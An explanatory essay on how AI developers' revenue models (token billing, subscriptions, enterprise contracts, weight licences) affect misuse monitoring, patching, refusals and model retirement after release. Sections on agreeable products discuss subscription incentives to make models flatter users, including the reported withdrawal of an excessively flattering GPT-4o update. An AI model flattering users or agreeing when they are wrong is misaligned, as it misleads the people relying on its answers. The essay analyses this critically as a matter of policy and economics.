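# How AI companies' revenue models affect safety work after release

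## What AI companies sell and what safety work remains after release

A large AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on text, images or other data. The developer's safety work continues after release because customers put the model to uses that nobody tested, attackers look for ways around its safeguards, and flaws come to light. Someone has to watch for misuse, repair the flaws and sometimes withdraw a version. This costs money, and a company's reasons for spending it depend in part on its revenue model, meaning how customers pay for its AI. Developers mostly earn money in four ways: they charge for the amount of text a model processes, sell subscriptions, negotiate contracts with organisations, or license the weights for customers to run themselves.

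### Four revenue models

A per-token API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the computers of the seller or a partner cloud company. The seller bills by the token, a piece of text that averages somewhat less than an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, so a job with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $2.40.

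Subscribers, usually individuals and small teams, pay a fixed periodic fee to use a hosted product within limits. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, Claude Max costs $100 a month and has two usage caps, one that resets every five hours and one that resets weekly. Within those caps, the fee doesn't depend on use, so a heavy abuser costs the seller money, whereas the same person would bring in revenue on a per-token API.

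An enterprise contract is negotiated with an organisation and sets price, privacy, support and permitted uses. Under its token-based ChatGPT Enterprise agreements, OpenAI charges $8 and $40 per million tokens for its GPT-6.2 Astra model, before any negotiated discount. Anthropic charges organisations a fee per employee seat that covers only access, and bills every token separately at API rates, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Anthropic's older contracts, which included some usage in the seat fee, end at each customer's next renewal. An enterprise customer in late 2026 may therefore pay by the token, as API customers do, under a contract that differs mainly in its other terms. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* lists features that include audit logs, customer-controlled encryption keys and custom data-retention rules, for organisations that buy at least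 20 seats.

In a weight sale, the customer pays for a licence to run a model's weights on its own computers. Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image-generating models, charged $999 a month for such a licence in September 2025, according to its *Overview & Pricing*. The fee covered 100,000 images, and each further image cost one cent, so a weight sale can also include charges based on use. The newer range in the company's *Frontier models you can customize* runs from 10,000 images a month to volumes negotiated case by case.

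Some developers let anyone download a model's weights for free, which is called open-weight release. This earns no revenue by itself, but a developer can attach conditions that steer large users towards a paid licence. For example, Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants free use of a model's weights except to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue.

Most large developers combine several of these revenue models. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to subscribers, enterprises and API customers, both directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Mistral AI sells subscriptions and licences for commercial self-hosting, and Black Forest Labs quotes combined prices for API access and weights. A single customer can also fall into more than one category. Anthropic's published comparison of plans lists $100 a month in API credits with a Max subscription.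 A company may therefore have good reason to investigate one customer and little reason to investigate another who uses the same model. Comparisons between whole companies are weak evidence about the effects of revenue models, because the revenue models overlap and the companies differ in many other ways.

### Who runs the model, and how the customer pays

Subscriptions and per-token APIs usually provide access to a hosted model, which runs on computers that the seller or its cloud partner controls, so the seller can observe or change it. A weight sale usually puts the model on the customer's machines. Payment by the token does not guarantee that the developer oversees the model.

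*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates the question of who hosts a model from its price. Users can host a model locally on their own hardware, or self-host it, a wider term that also covers rented cloud machines. They can also leave the hosting to another organisation, which may not be the developer and often charges by the token.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights. As the website Interconnected pointed out, anyone with enough computing power can now run the model without dealing with Moonshot. Few customers have that much. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H200 processor at about $32,000 in early 2025. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill at least a dozen H200s, or about $380,000 of processors before the cost of servers. It is easier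 to pay a company that hosts the model. Together AI's *Kimi K3* service charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output, and DeepInfra (2026) also hosts it.

A customer who uses Moonshot AI's K3 through Together AI pays in the same way as a customer of Anthropic's API, but the company running the model is not the one that built it. Together AI can read the traffic and switch the service off, while Moonshot can do neither. Moonshot may still earn something, because K3's licence requires any model-hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially.

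| Product | Who runs the model | How the customer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 through the API | Anthropic or a cloud partner | Per token |
| Claude Max | Anthropic | Flat monthly fee |
| GPT-6.2 Astra under a token-based enterprise contract | OpenAI | Per token, less negotiated discounts |
| FLUX [dev] under a self-hosting licence | The customer | Monthly fee, plus a charge per extra image |
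| Kimi K3 through Together AI | Together AI | Per token |

### The work that remains

Misuse monitoring is automated or human review of how customers use a model, meant to find and stop harmful use. It requires access to the model's inputs and outputs, and usually some storage of them, because a request for help with network code may look innocent until a reviewer sees the customer's earlier requests. Automated classifiers do most of the sorting. Staff then have to decide whether a suspicious customer is an attacker or someone with a legitimate purpose, such as a security firm testing a client's defences.

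Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Fable models for 30 days by default for this purpose, though eligible customers can obtain zero data retention, a contract term under which the seller keeps neither after processing. When its safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic often passes the question to a less capable model. It also runs verification programmes for professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards obstruct. The seller pays for the computing, storage and reviewers. False alarms also frustrate customers, and Anthropic revised the biology safeguards on an earlier model, Fable 5, to reduce them. Some sellers openly absorb the costs of safety work. OpenAI, for example, does not charge for automatic safety checks in Codex, its coding tool, when the customer signs in with a ChatGPT account, but it bills ordinary code review at the usual rates.

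A patch is any change that fixes a known flaw in a released model or product. It may alter the model's weights, the standing instructions the model receives with every request, the filters around it, or its permissions, such as whether it may send email or run code. Changing a filter or an instruction is comparatively quick. Changing the weights requires further training and then a new round of tests, because training that removes one fault can introduce another or break software that customers built around the old behaviour.

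Further training also brings diminishing returns, at least on the assumptions in a model of the AI market by the economist Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. There, a firm that builds a product on an AI model has a cost per unit of output of

c = a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the effective number of examples used in safety training, and b and β are positive constants. The second term is the cost of the model's remaining errors. If β is one half, halving that term takes four times as many examples and, because Tsoy lets the training bill grow in proportion to the data, four times the money. The formula borrows its shape from studies of how models improve with more data. Nobody has fitted it to the repair of released models, so it is a guide to the general pattern and no more.

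A company that hosts its model can fix it for every customer with one patch, while a company that licenses its weights can only offer customers a new file. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (August 2026) include no updates, require no maintenance, and allow the company to charge licensees for a corrected version. Such a company can sell repairs, but customers who decline to buy them keep running the flawed copy.

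Retirement means ending access to a model version. Retiring a hosted model is technically simple, because the seller just stops answering requests, and it saves money by freeing processors. But customers then have the expense of testing a replacement, and the seller may lose them to a competitor, so sellers prefer to give notice. Moonshot closed its hosted K2 models to new users on 31 October 2026 and planned to retire them by the end of December, according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. This looks like ordinary turnover, since the K3 series was already on sale. A dangerous flaw would leave less time for notice, and a sudden loss of access disrupts all customers at once, as happened when Fable 5 became unavailable for a period and Anthropic apologised.

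After a company distributes a model's weights, it depends on the people who hold them to retire the model. Black Forest Labs reserves the right to order its licensees to delete a model, but it relies on them to comply. A developer that releases open weights may not even have a contractual right to demand deletion. DeepInfra was still offering Kimi K3 in November 2026, after the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had marked the model as deprecated and recommended its successor.

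### Harm to outsiders, and security that buyers cannot see

Much of the damage from a misused model is external harm, meaning that it falls on people other than the seller and the paying customer. When a customer uses a model to write convincing fraudulent emails, the victims have no contract with anyone involved, so they cannot respond by canceling a subscription.

Computer security researchers encountered this problem long before AI companies did. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that systems often fail because the people in a position to protect them do not bear the losses. In his best-known example, cash machine fraud, American banks had to prove a customer wrong if they disputed a claim, while in Britain the burden of proof fell largely on the customer and banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security and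 got better results because they had reason to spend money where it would prevent losses. Anderson also noted that computer owners will pay to protect their own files but have little reason to pay to stop intruders from using their machines to attack a stranger's website.

A second problem would remain even if buyers bore every loss. Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) applies George Akerlof's analysis of used cars to software. Suppose half the cars for sale are sound and worth $2,000, half are bad and worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell which is which. Buyers will not offer more than the average, $1,500. Owners of sound cars will not sell at that price, so only bad cars sell, for about $1,000. Software buyers similarly cannot measure security before purchase, so they will not pay extra for it, and a vendor who spends heavily on it cannot recover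 the money.

AI buyers can judge quality somewhat better than Akerlof's used-car buyers, because they buy repeatedly and developers publish safety test results with new models. But those tests describe the model at release, and buyers learn little from them about how quickly the seller will fix flaws found later. Better information would help buyers judge this, but it would do little about harm to people other than the customer, since a customer can know that a seller polices fraud badly and still have no reason to care.

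In Tsoy's model, the seller's interests also differ from those of its own customers. One AI provider supplies several competing firms, and in the basic version only those firms suffer when the AI misbehaves. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. It can charge more for a safer model, but the firms keep part of the gain, so it may spend less on safety than would be best for the industry as a whole. Tsoy analyzes only everyday errors, such as bad advice from a travel agency's chatbot, not catastrophic risks. The shortfall should be larger when the AI harms outsiders, because they pay the provider no fee.

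### When a seller acts

These considerations fit into one rule. A seller acts when the revenue it protects, plus the liability and reputational loss it avoids, exceed the cost of the work plus the sales it gives up:

R + L > C + S

R is the revenue protected, L the liability and reputational loss avoided, C the cost of the work, and S the sales forgone.

In a hypothetical example, a customer brings a seller $100,000 a year in margin (revenue less the cost of serving the customer) and uses the model in a way that costs outsiders $1 million. Investigating costs $20,000, so a ban would cost the seller $120,000 in total, assuming that no other revenue depends on the outcome (R is zero). If lawsuits, fines and bad publicity cost the seller 5% of the harm to outsiders, L is $50,000 and the seller keeps the customer. At 15%, L is $150,000 and the seller bans the customer, although the harm to outsiders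 is still $1 million. The break-even point is 12%.

The risk of losing other customers can also change a seller's decision, as liability can. If other customers worth $80,000 a year would leave on hearing of the fraud, the seller that bears 5% has $130,000 at stake and now has a financial reason to act. The cost of finding abusers matters too, since the example assumes that the seller already knows whom to investigate. If only one investigation in five uncovers a real abuser, each discovery costs $100,000, the threshold rises to 20%, and the seller that bears 15% has no financial reason to look. Cheaper detection can therefore change a seller's conduct without any change in the law.

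How the customer pays mostly affects R and S. Who runs the model affects C, and if the weights are on a customer's own machines, the seller may be unable to see the prompts however much it spends. The rule describes a company that responds only to money, but managers and staff may also act from conviction. A company that does more safety work than its visible incentives require may have such people, or it may expect a larger L than outsiders can observe.

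## The case that continuing payment keeps a seller responsible

A company that hosts an AI model and charges by the month or by the token must keep its customers to keep earning, whereas a company that sells a program once keeps the money whatever happens afterwards. Because the model runs on the company's own machines, the company can also see how people use it and fix it for everyone at once. Supporters of this view argue that a seller that neglects its model loses income, so the revenue model gives it a reason to do safety work that nobody requires. They tend to present hosting and continuing payment as a package, though each can exist without the other.

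### What a host can see and change

OpenAI began offering access to its language models through an API in June 2020, starting with the GPT-3 family. It had released the previous model, GPT-2, in stages and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse, according to a comment it later submitted to a US government agency. GPT-3 was much more capable, and OpenAI did not release its weights.

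OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing the models. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. The models were so large that few organisations could have run them. And an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because the company could not predict how people would use the models and could not restrict an open-source model that turned out to be harmful. Only the revenue argument depends on payment, since OpenAI could have responded to misuse just as easily through a free API.

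OpenAI used its control heavily at first. It admitted customers to a private trial and reviewed each product before the customer could launch it. Reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the customer planned to deal with abuse. They worried most about products that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt, which OpenAI said could be made safer by measures such as output filters, length limits and human checks. OpenAI also promised to cut off customers who used the models for harassment, spam or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign).

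Toby Shevlane named this arrangement and made a general case for it in *Structured access* (2022). The developer lets people interact with a model at arm's length, restricts what they may do with it, and stops them from getting round the restrictions by modifying the model. Much of the case rests on the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, nobody can reverse them. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the same work, argues that a developer that hosts its model can avoid this problem, because it can learn of a serious harm from the way people use the model, then withdraw access or narrow what the model may do. For instance, OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 forbade targeted political advertising, and the company could enforce them by monitoring traffic and closing accounts.

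This argument concerns a host's ability to act, but a host that can act may still prefer not to. Shevlane acknowledged the worry that developers have their own commercial interests. He pointed out that OpenAI alone decided which applications to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party could make such decisions instead or that governments could eventually forbid some uses. He would have had less need for these proposals if he had trusted the revenue model to keep the host honest.

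OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) provides the best early evidence that hosts learn something useful. The company had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or political groups spread misleading content. It stopped hundreds of actors who tried to misuse GPT-3, but many had other aims, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's outputs, because earlier influence operations had used long misleading articles written by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

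A developer that had only published the weights would have found it very hard to learn this. But the account is OpenAI's own, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many abusers went unnoticed, so "hundreds" could be most of them or very few. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

### The income a seller stands to lose

The argument from payment depends on customers wanting a safer model and leaving if they don't get one. OpenAI had some evidence that customers want one. Its customers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, although OpenAI had built it for long-term research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), not because it expected the model to sell. Limits on the rate of requests, which OpenAI introduced to combat spam, also turned out to help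 customers control their spending.

But OpenAI expected safety and sales to conflict sometimes. More powerful systems would take longer to test, which would delay profits. Fully automated copywriting might suit paying customers and still fill the internet with bad text. The company said it would invest in safety even where this cost it money. That is a promise about its character, and it doesn't support the idea that its income would force it to make those investments.

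Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more recent version of the argument to Fortune magazine in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). He believes that selling to businesses brings the company's interest in safety closer to its customers'. He says consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. A manager at Salesforce, which sells business software, told Kahn that its customers in finance and health care had pushed it towards Anthropic because they considered the model more secure.

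It's harder to say how far this goes. Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance on tasks such as coding, and the design company Figma chose it for one product because it wrote good code. When business customers do ask for safety, they mostly want protection for themselves, for example against a chatbot that reveals company secrets or insults their clients. Amodei's contrast between business customers and advertisers doesn't help much in choosing between tokens and subscriptions, since businesses buy both.

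If a seller has 10,000 customers, each worth $100 a month after costs, and a flaw in its model drives away 5% of them, it loses $600,000 over a year. It therefore has good reason to pay $200,000 for a repair. If it had sold the same customers a permanent copy, it would already have their money, and the flaw would threaten only future sales. In the rule R + L > C + S, continuing payment raises R, the revenue that safety work protects.

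The example depends on how easily customers can leave. A business that changes models has to test the new one and often has to rewrite the software around it. If this work deters all but 1% of customers from leaving, the flaw costs the seller only $120,000 in a year, and a seller that considers only that year will not repair it. *Competition between Software-as-a-Service Vendors*, a game-theoretic study of hosted software, found that higher switching costs can let one vendor charge more and earn more while its competitor hardly makes a profit. A customer who pays monthly may therefore find it almost as hard to leave as one who has paid in full. Long enterprise contracts have a similar effect, because the seller has to persuade the customer to keep paying only at renewal.

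In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei said that Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes things harder. If that work always paid for itself in sales, it would relieve the pressure rather than add to it.

### Why a subscription seller may invest more

Economists had already studied recurring payment in ordinary software. Vidyanand Choudhary's *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service* (2007) compares two ways of selling a program. Under a perpetual licence, the customer pays once to use the program forever and can pay again for later upgrades. Under software as a service, the customer subscribes to a program that the publisher hosts.

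Choudhary's model has two periods and a publisher with no competitors. The publisher spends money on development, and its program improves as engineers finish new features. Subscribers get each feature when it is ready, while owners of a perpetual licence have to wait for the next version, which they can buy in the second period. The publisher makes them wait because, if it gave them each feature on completion, the next version would contain nothing new to them and they would not pay for it.

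An invented example illustrates the effect on investment. Suppose that engineers work steadily through the first year on features that will be worth $20 a year to a customer when complete. A subscriber has, on average, half of the features during the first year and all of them during the second, so receives $10 of value and then $20, or $30 in total. The owner of a perpetual licence gets nothing in the first year and $20 in the second. The subscription seller can therefore charge for 50% more value from the same development work, which gives it a stronger incentive to do more. If the cost of development rises with the square of the number of features built, it will build 50% more features than a seller of perpetual licences.

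Choudhary finds that a subscription seller invests more than a seller of perpetual licences "under most conditions". When it does, quality, the publisher's profit and the combined benefit to publisher and customers are all higher. A seller of perpetual licences may still have to work hard on a second version, because owners of the first won't pay for one that is barely better.

The software company Adobe had the kind of delay that Choudhary describes. According to The CMO Survey, a project at Duke University's business school, its engineers kept finishing features that customers couldn't get until the next launch, and launches came every 18 months. Adobe then replaced boxed software that cost between $1,300 and $2,600 with subscriptions, at $9.99 a month for one program or $52.99 for all of them, and began releasing features as soon as they were ready. This case can't confirm that subscriptions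 raise investment, because Adobe also wanted steadier revenue and new kinds of customers, and nobody knows what it would have built if it had kept selling boxed software.

Choudhary's result is hard to apply to safety because it comes from new features, which Choudhary treats separately from patches. A publisher has much less reason to save up a security fix for the next version, because buyers of boxed software expect such fixes between versions and withholding them would annoy the people it hopes will upgrade. *Patching the Cloud*, which does model defects, reaches the opposite result, with the hosted seller fixing a smaller share of them.

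The distinction between features and patches is less clear in AI. When a developer retrains a model to follow instructions better and produce less harmful text, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, the new model gives customers both an improvement they will pay for and a repair. Choudhary's reasoning plausibly applies to that kind of safety work. It doesn't apply to a filter that stops one customer from defrauding strangers, because no customer would count the filter as a feature.

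Choudhary's comparison also changes payment and hosting together. The subscriber pays periodically and uses a hosted program, while the perpetual licensee pays once and installs a copy. The extra investment comes from delivering features sooner, which owes more to hosting than to periodic payment. Black Forest Labs' licence for its image models separates the two, since customers pay monthly to run the weights themselves, and the terms include no updates.

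### Token fees and fixed fees in Tsoy's model

Tsoy's market model has one provider and several competing firms. It comes closer to isolating the effect of payment, because the provider offers its AI as a service in every version and only the fee changes. The provider first chooses its safety training and bargains over the fees. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally how much to produce. Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step, so the provider chooses its safety training knowing how the firms will respond.

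A firm that pays a token fee pays the provider a margin on every token. A firm with what Tsoy calls a subscription pays a fixed sum and gets its tokens at the provider's cost. The margin makes each additional booking more expensive for a travel agency, so the agency sells fewer bookings, uses the AI less, and loses some customers to rivals. The fixed sum doesn't have this effect because it stays the same however many bookings the agency sells.

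The damage from a token fee depends on the ratio

A/(Mq*) = 2(2 + γ(m − 2)) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

where A is the profit a firm loses when its cost per unit rises by one dollar, and Mq* is the number of units it sells, and hence the money the provider collects from a one-dollar fee on each. The number of firms is m, and γ measures how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). With ten firms and a γ of 0.8, the ratio is 16.8/11.04, or about 1.52. A firm therefore gives up $1.52 for every dollar that reaches the provider.

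Suppose the AI is worth $100 to a firm, and the firm and the provider have equal bargaining power. They settle on a fee that costs the firm $50. If the fee is a fixed sum, the provider receives the whole $50, but with a fee per token it receives about $33, and the firm loses the other $17 through lower sales. Safety training makes the AI worth more to the firm, but with a fee per token the provider receives about a third of that increase instead of half, so it does less safety training.

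Tsoy's formula for the provider's training, in the case where the firms also do some, is

n_s = (m φ ρ (λ/λ_p) (Mq*/B))^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here n_s is a number of training examples, φ is the provider's bargaining power, and λ and λ_p are the costs of an example to a firm and to the provider. The provider's general data suits a firm less well than the firm's own data, so n of the provider's examples help as much as n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is the transferability. Only B depends on the type of fee. It equals Mq* under a subscription and A under a token fee. If ρ is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and n_s under a token fee is (1/1.52)², or about 43%, of its value under a subscription.

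The gap is much smaller when the firms' products are less alike, as the formula shows for ten firms and the same transferability:

| Substitutability γ | A/(Mq*) | n_s under token fees, as a share of its subscription value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 66% |
| 0.8 | 1.52 | 43% |

The 43% measures the provider's safety training, not the safety of the finished product, so it supports fixed fees less strongly than it appears to. The provider chooses the lower of n_s and a second threshold, n_b, and n_s is lower as long as the firms still do safety training of their own. Each firm then makes up whatever the provider leaves undone, until its product reaches the firm's most profitable level of safety, which is the same under both types of fee.

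For example, suppose bargaining power is equal and a training example costs a firm four times what it costs the provider. The provider then trains on 100 examples under a subscription and 43 under token fees (Tsoy counts the untrained model's baseline safety as one example). To each firm, these are worth 10 and 6.6 examples of its own. A firm that wants the equivalent of 20 of its own examples adds 10 under the subscription and 13.4 under token fees, so its product is equally safe either way. The total training bill is about 14% lower under the subscription, because the provider's training serves all ten firms at once, while each firm has to pay for its own.

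The fee affects the product's safety only when the provider does so much safety training that the firms stop training altogether, because safety then depends on the provider's amount, n_b. If the firms in the example wanted only 5 training examples' worth of safety, the provider would train on about 44 under a subscription and 31 under token fees, and the firms would add none. With β, the exponent in Tsoy's cost formula, at one half, the model's remaining errors would cost about 8% less under the subscription, which is a real but fairly small advantage for fixed fees.

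Tsoy's "subscription", a fixed fee plus tokens at cost, is closer to an enterprise contract than to a consumer plan such as Claude Max, which doesn't charge for tokens within its caps. But even Anthropic's enterprise plan falls somewhere between Tsoy's two types, because its token rates presumably include a profit.

The basic model covers only everyday errors whose losses fall on the customer firms. It leaves out catastrophic harm and harm to outsiders, such as a fraud victim who has never dealt with either company. The provider also makes its only safety decision before it sells anything, so the model can explain why a provider would release a safer product under one kind of fee, but not whether it would repair a flaw discovered later.

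Tsoy's extension to several providers counts against the idea that the fear of losing customers keeps a seller careful. In it, a firm with an offer from another provider can bargain for a lower fee. The first provider earns less but still receives the same share of any further gain from safety, so it does exactly as much safety training as before.

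## The case that payment for use rewards tolerating harm

A host can see and stop misuse, but that ability doesn't give it a reason to act. If it charges for use, almost every step against a harmful customer reduces its income. It earns little or nothing from a request it refuses, less from a customer it slows down, and nothing more from one it bans. On this view, such a company will tolerate harm as long as it falls on other people.

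A hypothetical customer sends a million requests a month, each earning the seller two cents after costs, or $20,000 in all. Refusing one request in a hundred costs the seller $200 a month. Accepting only half the requests costs $10,000, and banning the customer costs the full $20,000. If 500 such customers use the same version of the model, withdrawing it for a week costs about $2.3 million. In the rule R + L > C + S, these amounts are all part of S, the sales forgone. A seller that cared only about money would therefore refuse individual requests fairly readily, ban customers reluctantly and withdraw a model only under heavy pressure. It would do so even where refusals do little to stop someone who can rephrase the request.

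These figures assume the seller has spare processors. If it is short of them, it can sell a banned customer's share to someone else, so it loses very little. The argument therefore applies best to a seller with idle processors and a few large customers.

### What a seller earns from a refused answer

How much a refusal costs the seller also depends on the seller's billing rules, which Anthropic changed during 2026. In May, customers paid for any output they had received before a refusal, according to Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*. In June the company released Fable 5, whose classifiers often blocked harmless work. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) told developers in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic would not charge for the input if a classifier blocked a request before the model produced any output. If the classifier blocked an answer partway through, the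 customer paid for the input and the output so far, according to the company's *Refusals and fallback*.

By September Anthropic had begun charging for some of the early blocks as well. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists three categories: biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs).

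| When the classifier blocks a request | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output, for cybersecurity | No charge | No charge |
| Before any output, for biology, distillation or language-model development | No charge | Customer pays for the input |
| Partway through an answer | Customer pays for the input and the output so far | Same |

Per-token billing doesn't by itself make refusals expensive for the seller. Suppose a job would have brought in $2.40, including $1.60 for input, but a classifier blocks it at the start. If the seller doesn't charge for blocked jobs, it receives nothing. If it charges for the input, it receives $1.60 and doesn't have to generate an answer, so it may make more profit on the refusal than on the completed job.

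Anthropic also recovers some of the income when it passes blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus, because it charges Opus rates for the answer. Its own apps do this automatically and keep the rest of the conversation on Opus unless the user switches back, but API customers have to set it up themselves. If a request to Opus earns half as much profit as one to Fable, blocking a Fable request without charge costs Anthropic half the profit instead of all of it.

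Anthropic refunds part of the cost of switching to a new model after a block. A model normally stores the earlier part of a long conversation to avoid processing it again, but a new model has to process that text from the start. Processing and storing it usually costs the customer 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price. After a block, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price instead, as Bricken and colleagues explained. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a similar credit for customers of Amazon's cloud platform.

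When refusals are free, the seller loses income on every false alarm. If only one blocked request in twenty is abusive, the seller gives up the income from twenty requests to stop one abuser. This gives the seller a good reason to make its classifier more accurate, but making it more lenient also saves the money, and is cheaper and much harder for outsiders to notice. Charging for refusals removes this pressure and makes innocent customers pay for the seller's mistakes. Anthropic says it charges for early blocks only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, and that it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge is small for an attacker with short prompts. At Fable 5.2's input price, 10,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $160, and a million would cost $16,000.

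Blocking requests in two of the three categories protects Anthropic's future revenue, since distillation and help with building language models can both strengthen its competitors. A seller paid by the token would want to block those requests anyway. The biology safeguards are harder to explain this way. In September Anthropic was advising professional biologists and drug developers not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1, because the safeguards blocked so much of their work. It was turning away customers who could have paid well. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justified the trade-off by saying that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

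A company that considered only this month's token sales wouldn't have done that, but one that also feared a catastrophe might have, because the liability and lost reputation could destroy it. The argument that sellers tolerate harm is more convincing for fraud, where each loss is modest and victims can rarely trace it to a particular model.

### Metered and flat fees

Suppose a heavy abuser uses computing that costs the seller $5,000 a year. A seller that charges per token, at twice the cost of the computing, receives $10,000 and makes $5,000. A seller that charges a subscription of $200 a month receives $2,400 and loses $2,600. Banning the abuser therefore costs the per-token seller $5,000 a year and saves the subscription seller $2,600.

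But the subscription seller would save just as much by banning an honest programmer who used the same amount of computing. It also has no such reason to ban an abuser who uses little. A fraudster who has the model write 100 tailored emails a day, at 300 tokens each, uses about 11 million output tokens a year. Even at Fable 5.2's full price, those tokens would cost $438, so a fraudster on the $200-a-month plan is worth roughly $2,000 a year to the seller. A flat fee gives the seller a reason to limit how much customers use the model, which is a poor measure of how much harm they do.

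Claude Max caps how much a subscriber can use the model, whatever the purpose. These caps hinder mass spam and the resale of access to a single account, but they don't stop someone who needs only one good answer to a dangerous question.

Flat fees have a clearer advantage when a seller refuses a single request. The refusal doesn't reduce the subscription fee, and it saves the computing the answer would have needed. The seller's only risk is annoying subscribers so much that they leave. A per-token seller runs the same risk and also loses the sale, unless it charges for refusals.

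As Anthropic moves its remaining enterprise customers to token billing, its largest accounts will increasingly be the ones where a ban costs it most.

### Agreeable products

Subscriptions instead give the seller a reason to make the model agreeable. The most profitable subscriber renews every month but seldom uses the product. To keep such subscribers, the seller needs them to like the model, and people often like a model that agrees with them, even when it is wrong. Advertising adds a reason to prolong conversations, because longer ones leave room for more advertisements. Both incentives may lead to harm for customers, but customers who enjoy being flattered won't cancel because of it.

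Dario Amodei's 2025 contrast between business customers and advertising rests on this concern. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, developed the concern in an essay for The New York Times in February 2026. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's published principles, but feared that the company would come to depend on the income and then have strong reasons to override its own rules. She was particularly worried because people had confided in ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs, which could make advertising unusually manipulative.

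Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude would carry no advertising. It argued that advertising would reward the company for keeping people in conversation, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns money from subscriptions and businesses, so it was also promoting its own revenue model. Its argument applies less neatly to subscriptions, because a seller gains nothing from longer conversations but still gains from flattering users if flattery leads them to renew.

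OpenAI replied that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it did not optimise the product for time spent. It had written in August 2025 that it cared more about whether people got what they came for, although it also tracked whether they came back. Sam Altman, its chief executive, responded to Anthropic that users would reject intrusive advertising and that OpenAI wanted to serve people who couldn't pay for a subscription. His point about users assumes that a seller behaves well because it fears losing customers. That fear discourages advertisements that users can see and dislike, but it doesn't discourage flattery that they enjoy.

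In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, after users complained that it was too warm. In August, it restored GPT-4o for paying users who missed it, after complaints of too little warmth. The wish to keep subscribers can evidently push a company to make its models either more or less warm, depending on which users complain.

### Selling first and fixing later

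The case against payment for use also applies to flaws in the AI model itself, and the relevant theory comes from research on ordinary software. *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Writing a patch takes skilled work, but once it exists, another copy costs practically nothing.

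Suppose a patch costs $1 million to write. That is $100 per customer with 10,000 customers and $1 with a million. A carmaker replacing a $100 part pays $100 per car however many it has sold. The software firm can therefore release early, let the market grow, and repair the program when the cost per customer is low. A firm that is better at patching can release even earlier.

Early release can be good for buyers because they get to use the program sooner. If a program is worth $100 a month to a buyer when it works properly, and its flaws cost the buyer $20 a month, releasing it six months early gives that buyer $480 of value before subtracting the price. The buyer loses only if the flaws cost more than the program is worth, or if the seller hides them and charges for a sound program. But if the same flaws also cost strangers $90 a month, the buyer still gains $80 a month while the buyer and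 strangers together lose $10 a month, and neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to wait.

The final version of *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006) finds that a monopolist releases its program later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society, contrary to the usual complaint about careless software companies. The likely reason is that the monopolist collects only part of what customers gain from having the program sooner. The 2003 version also considers two rival firms. The firm whose product offers customers more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs at first, but it also spends more on patches. This case probably describes AI companies better than the monopoly does, because they compete hard with one another.

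The model supports only part of the critics' case. It explains why a seller would release a flawed product, but it doesn't predict that the seller will neglect the product afterwards. In the model, a software monopolist spends more on support after release than a maker of physical goods with comparable costs.

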